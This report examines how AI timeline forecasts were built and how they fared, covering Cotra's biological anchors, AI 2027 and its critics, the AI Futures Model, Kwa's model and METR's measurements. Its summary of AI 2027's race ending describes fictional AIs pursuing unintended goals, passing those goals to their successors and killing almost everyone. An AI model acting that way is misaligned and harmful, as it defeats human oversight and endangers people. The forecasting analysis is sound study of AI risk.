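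Karnofsky used the model to decide which probabilities he could take seriously. Cotra projected that by 2060 developers would be able to afford almost any training run anyone has imagined needing, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky therefore put the chance of transformative AI by then at 50%, and could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%. For 2100 he said two in three, with a range from one in three to 90%. For 2036 he said at least 10%, and would have had trouble understanding anyone who went above 50%.

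This more modest use of the model suits the evidence better. A foundation deciding whether to take AI seriously needs to know whether 10% by 2036 is defensible, and the exact median matters less. But Karnofsky's bounds still depend on Cotra's trends. If effective compute grows much faster than she projected, a developer will have abundant compute long before 2060, and the 50% ceiling for 2036 loses its justification. Kokotajlo's forecast of 63% before 2033 is already above that ceiling, although it is for a differently defined system.

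### Which inputs were wrong?

Effective compute grew much faster than Cotra expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Crox put the growth at 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in computing power with a threefold gain from algorithms. Over five years, the expected rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the measured rate by about 140,000.

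Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation, even though she was writing before the boom in data centres. Her larger error was in algorithms, which she assumed would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure is 200%. She also made a smaller error by not accounting for developers running each training job for longer.

She had warned that this was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between two and three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities that a transformative model would need. Later research suggested that she should have shortened it instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by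 then and algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the frontier. Her adjustment made the error worse, but the original figure was also too slow, since halving every 16 months is a gain of only 68% a year.

Using other forecasters' inputs would not have made the model more accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, in which superforecasters predicted several of the quantities Cotra's model uses. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their answers into the model. With their median inputs, it gives about a 3% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 20% by 2050, less than half of Cotra's own figures. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, so the later dates must come from their pessimism about computing prices and spending.

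The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two guesses. He mainly criticised the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, but he also mentioned briefly that the forecast for algorithms, the model's weak spot, rested on very little evidence. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noted that Cotra had entered the trends as single numbers when she should have entered distributions. Her model allowed a wide range for how much computation AI would need but almost none for how fast algorithms would improve. With a realistic range for algorithmic progress, it would have given a probability of more than 8% by 2030.

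Astral Codex Ten also concludes that the "seconds" version of the horizon is now ruled out, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which concerns feedback during training, with METR's time horizons, which concern the tasks a model can complete afterwards. A model trained one sentence at a time may be able to write a whole essay, as Karnofsky pointed out in *Forecasting transformative AI*, so success at long tasks doesn't show that training needed a long horizon.

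### AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, algorithms and chips improve on a fixed schedule no matter how capable AI becomes. Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, changed this in a 2023 model of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative. He made progress depend on the amount of research going into it. As AI takes over more of the tasks in designing chips and algorithms, it adds to that research, which speeds up progress and lets AI take over still more tasks.

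This feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch's inputs, the date moved to 2030. Correcting the growth rates therefore moved the date slightly more than adding the feedback did.

GATE (2025), Epoch's own model of the whole economy, includes a similar loop. AI automates work, which raises output, and investors put some of the extra output into chips and into research on hardware and algorithms. How quickly this happens depends on what investors expect to earn and how fast they can build. Users can change these assumptions in an online version, which changes the projected date of full automation.

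Astral Codex Ten notes that the corrected model's date of 2030 matches current opinion, and finds the story of the biological anchors encouraging for forecasters because correcting one or two inputs fixes the result. This is a weak test of the model because AGI as Davidson defined it has not arrived, so the date can only be compared with other forecasts, and because Crox chose the inputs with five more years of data than Cotra had. It is also unclear whether her original forecast was 20 years off, since the economic growth she was predicting could come well after AGI.

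## How did AI 2027 arrive at its date?

AI 2027 started with a date, whereas Cotra started with computing power and worked towards one. In early 2024, more than a year before publication, the team set the arrival of AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median at the time, and wrote a story that led there. They built two statistical models alongside the story, and both gave 2027 as one of the most likely years.

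### How the team wrote the story

In 2021 Kokotajlo published a set of predictions called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In his introduction to AI 2027, he says he had meant to continue to AGI but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. He worked on AI 2027 with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, each time working out what would most plausibly happen next, until they reached an ending. They scrapped an early version and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of governments and companies and decide how each would act.

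Lifland told AXRP that always choosing the most plausible next step can make a story too uneventful. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer using this method will never include it, even though the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. The team tried to avoid this problem, but Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events.

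AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI, and in January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace. China steals Agent-2 in February. During 2027, OpenBrain's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task, and they develop goals that their makers didn't intend. Someone leaks the warning signs to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company managers votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing. The AIs train their successors to share their goals, robots build an economy that can run without people, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down a little, switches to a safer way of building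 AI, and ends up with systems that do what their makers want, though a few people may hold most of the power.

The authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote the second ending partly to see what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write an ending in which making AI safe takes much longer than a few months and humanity still succeeds, but they couldn't find a version with believable geopolitics.

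The story is accompanied by five supporting forecasts on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The team put the computing figures directly into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when changing the story's dates would have meant rewriting much of it. According to Lifland, these two mainly served to explain the team's reasoning, although the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing between milestones.

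### Why 2027?

In a later account of how the team chose the year, Kokotajlo said his median came from a mixture of arguments about training and a crude early version of what became the second timeline model. According to Lifland, who explained the arguments on the AXRP podcast, Kokotajlo thought the AI systems of early 2024 were already good at most things except long projects, which require an AI to notice its mistakes, change its approach and keep going. Developers had done little training aimed at this, so increasing it by a few factors of ten might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark on which AI would still be short of the top score after 2027 if trends continued.

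METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, a few weeks before AI 2027 came out, so the AI 2027 team can't have derived the year from that trend. By then, the team's modelling and other new evidence had moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028. The team considered setting the story a year later, but decided this would take a lot of time and barely change the story's implications.

Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten the story if the models had made 2027 look implausible. The models were therefore a check on the year, but not a very independent one, because members of the same team chose most of the inputs. The work still changed some of their minds. Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from the mid-2030s, a year before publication, to about 2031.

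### Extending the time-horizon trend

Both timeline models forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, a higher bar than the automated coder in the project's later work. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

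The simpler model extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. In the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the team admits to liking straight lines on graphs as a starting point for forecasts. These are the main inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start (80% success) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
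| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay the same | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get slower | 10% | 10% |

The horizons are measured in working time. Lifland thinks an AI able to do six-month projects could probably replace a company's coders. But he requires a ten-year horizon on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed were not the best experts and often didn't know the code.

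In each run, the simulation draws a value for every uncertain input, counts the doublings needed and adds up the time they take. It then adds a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about a month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. The model's probability of a superhuman coder by a given date is the share of its thousands of runs that produce one by then.

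With a constant doubling time, Jurkovic's median inputs require ten doublings, which take 45 months and end in December 2028. Lifland's require just over sixteen, which end in 2031. But the model's median was 2027 for both of them, because two assumptions bring the date forward. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research, so that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 5.5 times as fast (Jurkovic) or 8.5 times as fast (Lifland). It also assumes that the doublings may get faster.

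### How the horizon becomes infinite

When the doublings get faster in this model, each takes 10% less time than the one before. More generally, if the first takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before, the total time for n doublings is

S = T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying this by r and subtracting the result cancels all but two terms, which leaves S − rS = T − Trⁿ. Therefore

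S = T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is less than 1, rⁿ approaches zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − r) months. With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, that is 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, without counting any help from AI research.

The starting point hardly affects this date. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of ten working years from three different starts:

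| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting 60 billion times lower adds more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. When a Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the team's code, the most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the other runs now took much longer.

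Lifland answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability that doublings get faster, because the reasons for expecting this apply mainly to long tasks. That is fair, but the date is still very sensitive to T and r. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the time for the horizon to become infinite from 45 months to 90. The original model used a fixed value of 0.9 for r, and Lifland told AXRP that the team had simply picked it because it seemed about right.

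### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second model, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks designed by METR. He and Jurkovic first estimated when AI would score 1.5 on five of the tasks, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours each. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6. They then listed what such an AI would still lack, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates. The medians, in months, were:

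| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulation draws from a wide range around each median, then shortens the total to account for AI helping with the research. It also assumes that if no superhuman coder has arrived by about 2028, progress will slow because companies will struggle to keep adding researchers and computing power.

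The largest disagreement is over work without ready-made tests. Lifland thought an AI that could complete long, difficult projects would probably generalise to vaguer ones. But he noted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. FutureSearch thought an AI would struggle with the shifting and often unstated wishes of dozens of colleagues. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch adds that a team of AI agents has to work out how to divide up a project and combine the results.

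One critic objects in *Comments on AI 2027* that this kind of forecast has a poor record, because people tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply is that with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer that solving them would leave AI far from replacing programmers. The "anything else" row is meant to allow for undiscovered gaps, but nobody has data on how large that allowance should be.

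The forecasters also gave overall dates that took account of factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. The published medians for a superhuman coder, with 80% ranges, were:

| Forecast (April 2025) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
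| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The story also depends on AI going from superhuman coding to superintelligence within 2027, which the takeoff forecast covers. For each step, the team estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, then divided that time by the expected speed-up from AI. For example, a step that would take people three years would take about seven months with a fivefold speed-up. Lifland told AXRP that the estimates of human research time were rougher than those of the speed-ups, some of which drew on surveys.

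### What titotal found

In June 2025 titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of both timeline models after going through the code. The main complaint was that the team had given 40% to 45% of the probability to one unusual curve with very little evidence for it.

The team argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks should be easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. In the model it takes over a third less time. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The team also pointed to METR's data, in which the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 but every three and a half months from 2024. The faster doubling could equally be a one-off improvement or a switch to a faster but constant rate.

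The team's third argument for an accelerating trend was that the data did not account for companies releasing models sooner after training them. Accounting for this would instead show slower improvement than the graph does. If companies held older models longer before release, they reached those earlier levels sooner than the release dates suggest, so the progress since then took more time.

To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months. With more curves to choose from and some excuses for excluding points that didn't fit, titotal could forecast a superhuman coder within a year, in ten years or never.

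The write-up and the code also differed. The write-up described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, which predicted a score of 1.5 in 2026, but the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding that the write-up did list those ranges. In the "exponential" runs, each doubling was supposed to take the same time, but progress accelerated once the code added AI's help with research. A graph that the authors had shared as AI 2027's prediction didn't come from either model.

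Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped the argument about release dates, and accepted that the model might be better without RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version that predated METR's trend. The team paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. But Lifland defended using judgement where data were lacking, because no existing trend covers everything that matters. He thought the model was still the least bad one available, and that publishing it let people like titotal improve it.

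Lifland also thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 remained a serious possibility. He had already revised the models in May, after comments from Peter Johnson, mainly to allow for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. This moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. The revised models still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance by the end of 2027. Lifland said the chance would be smaller but still above 10% without built-in acceleration.

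Lifland first wrote that titotal's criticisms were not strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly, but later added that the resulting changes might well do so. In December 2025 the team disclosed another error, in its formula for how much AI speeds up research. In the team's example, algorithms should have improved 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code had them improving 3.06 times as fast. The error had made the benchmarks-and-gaps median about nine months too early. The team released a replacement model the same month.

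They also added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. This reliance was not prominent in the version they first posted, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*. By adding the warning, they conceded much of titotal's case. The critique shows that the models added little independent evidence for 2027, though not that the year was impossible or even very unlikely. titotal advised people to look for plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI instead of relying on forecasts like this one.

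### A likely year, but not the median

Kokotajlo wrote in the first footnote on the website that 2027 was no longer his median, and he also told the journalist Kevin Roose. He has said he didn't expect people to make such a big deal of it.

Readers had some reason to take the year as a prediction, since it was in the title and the website called the scenario the authors' "best guess". AI 2027 also describes AI's progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess", which is easy to mistake for a claim about the year. The guess is about how fast AI improves once it can do most of a research engineer's job, and the authors thought this could be five times slower or faster.

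In the AXRP interview, released in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier, Lifland said the title had helped draw more attention to the date than the team expected. He was glad that many readers came to think AI could advance quickly, but some fixated on exactly 2027 or were annoyed that it wasn't the team's median. He was also disappointed that few people had written good alternative scenarios. The replacement model caused confusion too, because journalists attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo although the page labelled it correctly.

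He still defends the exercise, and now thinks it much more likely that the doublings will get faster, because AI should eventually be better than people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. But that doesn't determine when this will happen. Filan asked whether somebody with different intuitions could fit the same data and put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027 with equal justification. Lifland replied that this is unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extend and what level of it would count as full automation. He thought METR's trend had come closest to being one they could agree on, but AI was already nearing the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

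## How sensitive are the later timeline models?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 models with a single, larger one, the AI Futures Model, and forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than before. By November 2026 the authors were again forecasting 2027, this time for a more demanding milestone. Changes to the model caused most of the first shift, while new evidence and new guesses about AI caused most of the second.

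### From coding to superintelligence in three stages

The first stage of the model ends with the automated coder. The AI Futures Project again starts from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess at the horizon an automated coder needs. It now converts that horizon into effective compute and simulates when the leading company will have that much. Growth may slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy, money or recruits. As in the AI 2027 time-horizon model, it may also speed up because AI helps or because the doublings get easier.

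The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human at "research taste" and makes human researchers obsolete. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It matters more once coding is automated, because computing power then limits how many experiments a company can run. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when the automated coder arrives, or if its taste improves quickly.

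In the third stage AI improves itself, first reaching TED-AI and then superintelligence. Superintelligence here means that, at nearly every cognitive task, the AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but new ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the one before, even without more chips. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of his simulations the doublings get faster. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months to a speed-up that stalls until companies build more computing power.

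### Five years later, with little new data

METR's measurements supply the starting horizon and its recent growth. The authors estimated how fast research taste improves from records of how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. They had much less evidence for the horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo didn't know whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The authors call the step from skill at AI research to general ability "very rough".

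The project compared the old and new models using Lifland's median settings and the old milestone, the superhuman coder. The old time-horizon model gave January 2027 if doublings get easier and September 2028 if they don't. The new one gave December 2031. The project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
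| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments now limits research | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Only about seven months of the delay came from METR's 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. The largest contribution came partly from correcting a mistake. The authors hadn't realised that their old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research work, software would improve twice as fast for ever, even though discoveries get harder to make.

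Lifland then used his judgement to move the model's median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His 10% and 90% dates were mid-2027 and 2085. He had made a similar correction to the old model and was glad he had.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range in both directions. He also tested its main assumption, that the trend accelerates. When he made the trend steady and changed nothing else, his forecast for an automated coder became five years later, 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the forecast was 2030.

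### Eight parameters instead of 33

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a much smaller model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He had found the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, very complex and extremely sensitive to the parameter that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. This parameter is much like the ratio r in the AI 2027 model, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine this parameter precisely, so he left it out of his model.

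His model has eight parameters and two main equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it is improving. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The larger v is, the more quickly gains in capability lead to automation.

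The two equations form a loop. Better software raises f, and people then concentrate on the tasks that remain. At 50% automation, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% it gets 100 times as much. Software therefore improves faster, which raises f again. Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. In the model, AI never fully automates the last tasks, so people remain the bottleneck, and superhuman research taste is left out.

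The median date for 99% automation is around the middle or end of 2032, but Kwa doesn't put much weight on it. The result depends most on β and v. A rough calculation shows how much v matters. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(4.6/v). Kwa assumed that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor ranges from about 1,000 to 240 million. If effective compute kept growing at his starting rate of 13-fold a year, that would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

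Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. In his own model, they arrive after 2036 only if automation is slow and returns diminish steeply. But he built the model in about 15 hours from parts of earlier ones, and its inputs are "basically educated guesses" drawn partly from other timeline models. Its agreement with the AI Futures Model is therefore weak evidence that either is right. He also can't easily test it on the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

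### The trend nobody can measure any more

The AI Futures Model's main input became hard to measure soon afterwards. METR says measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best AI models reached that level in the first half of 2026.

METR finds the 50% horizon by fitting a curve to an AI's success rates on tasks of different lengths. When an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of tasks or lies beyond all of them. METR could write longer tasks, but it also has to pay skilled people to complete them, so the cost rises with the horizon. Kokotajlo also noted in December that the people METR used for the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and that an AI that gets better at some tasks can end up with a shorter horizon because of how METR fits the curve.

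He feared that METR would have more or less given up measuring long horizons by 2027. Without accurate measurements, forecasters would be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or had begun to shoot up. The model's date depends most on which of these is happening.

The horizon also varies with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. The horizon is two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. An AI with a 16-hour horizon on METR's scale might therefore manage 320 hours of easily checked work but only five to eight hours of ordinary company work.

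Redwood didn't think the gap between METR's tasks and company work was growing quickly. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI to argue that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening every month. OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If he is right, a forecaster could extend METR's trend perfectly and still get a date that is too early.

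### Coding speed as a substitute

The AI Futures Project still relied on the time horizon in April 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Part of the change came about because Kokotajlo lowered his guess for the time horizon an automated coder needs.

On 16 August the AI Futures Project wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses" and added two others. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of this method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles every d months. Going from an uplift of u to the U that an automated coder would provide takes

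d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, which give 21 months and a date of May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Changed input | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly his lower bound | Spring 2030 |
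| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

These dates are less than three years apart, whereas Kwa found a 21-year spread from varying a single time-horizon parameter. Uplift needs only about four more doublings, so disagreement about whether they will speed up has less effect on the date.

But uplift is also hard to measure. The lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, but they may be overestimating. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, so timing a single task no longer measures how much faster they work.

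All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This is only mild reassurance, because the same few people chose the inputs. Their own final forecasts for the automated coder still differed widely:

| Forecaster (August 2026) | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
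| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three 10% dates are within five months of each other, while the 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. Using the model brought its authors much closer to agreement on how soon the automated coder could arrive than on how late it might arrive.

### A surprise in November

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than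 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, though Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they kept only the AI Futures Model simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the median later.

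The filtered forecast of February 2027 deserves less trust than the simple extrapolations. Simulations with such a large speed-up were rare, so the forecast comes from the model's more extreme settings. Filtering also assumes that only the settings were wrong and not the equations, but the authors are still trying to work out why the model failed.

METR's estimate is also hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the acceleration is real, but points out that it is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. With public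 models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

METR's evidence also comes from one company, while Naam's comes from two others. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it hasn't published comparable figures. Both could be right, since an AI could greatly speed up research by doing well-defined tasks while still failing at long, messy ones.

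### Is the extra detail worth it?

The AI Futures Project defends its model by saying that it lets other people see and change the assumptions. The model's history supports this. The authors could find their mistake about diminishing returns because they had written the assumption into equations, and Kwa could find the 21-year swing because the parameter was there to adjust.

Kwa objects that complex models, although they can be more accurate, are more sensitive to their assumptions, easier to overfit and harder to understand. Being able to change a parameter doesn't help a reader who has no evidence about its value. A model with 33 parameters can produce a median such as December 2031, which looks far more precise than guesses about research taste can justify. The detail is much more useful for finding out which guesses affect the forecast than for choosing a year.

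A forecaster can also follow a timeline model against their better judgement. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that events would follow AI 2027 with a delay of only a year or two. The model gave later dates, and he mostly went with it because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. Eleven months later, he was forecasting 2027 again.

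## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Forecasters have predicted AI's test scores fairly well a year or so ahead, but they have done worse at predicting revenue and the public's reaction. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when HLMI or superintelligence will arrive, because neither exists and most of the forecast dates are still in the future.

Some near-term predictions are too vague to score as written. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting the prediction as wrong if, by July 2027, AI is obviously unable to automate AI research, remote scientific work or most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood took Anthropic to mean a probability of about 50%, and put its own at 6%. Even a clear failure would be weak evidence against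 Anthropic's judgement, because half of all events with a 50% chance don't happen, so it takes many forecasts to judge someone who gives probabilities.

### The milestones from 2016

Five of the narrower milestones from Grace's 2016 survey show how mixed the results are:

| Milestone | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Missed |
| Translate as well as an amateur fluent in both languages | 2024 | Met |
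| Write a school history essay that gets a high grade and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Met about three years early |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Not yet due, but only partly met |
| Prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals | 2060 | Likely to come decades early |

It is hard to say exactly when AI could translate well enough to meet the survey's description. The survey question covered most kinds of text in most popular languages, and chatbots could translate these at an amateur's level by 2024. Anyone who thinks the translation software of 2020 was already good enough would say the forecast date was too late.

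The essay forecast is easier to judge. ChatGPT could write a decent history essay when OpenAI released it in November 2022, and in March 2023 GPT-4 got the top grade on the AP US History exam, which includes essays. Ordinary plagiarism detectors didn't catch ChatGPT's essays because they look for copied text. If the essay also has to get past the AI detectors that schools bought later, the date is less certain.

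Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. But the truck-driving milestone requires machines to do the job better and more cheaply than truckers, and a few motorway routes are only part of that job.

The survey's largest error is likely to be its forecast for mathematics. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of predictions made that January, describes AI proving dozens of obscure theorems by the summer. The forecaster first thought that a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top journal that year had already failed, but then found the case more ambiguous. The survey's milestone is stricter, because machines must do this routinely and on their own, but few people would now expect it to take until 2060.

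AI reached the essay milestone earlier than forecast and will probably reach the mathematics one early too, but it missed the forecast date for laundry and may miss the one for trucks. HLMI can't arrive until AI has mastered the task that takes it longest, so a respondent could be right about most of the milestones and still misjudge the date of HLMI by decades.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

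In early 2026 the AI 2027 team checked its scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) expresses each result as a multiple of the scenario's pace, so something that was predicted to take six months but took nine scores 0.67. Overall, the team estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
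|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (a coding test) by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

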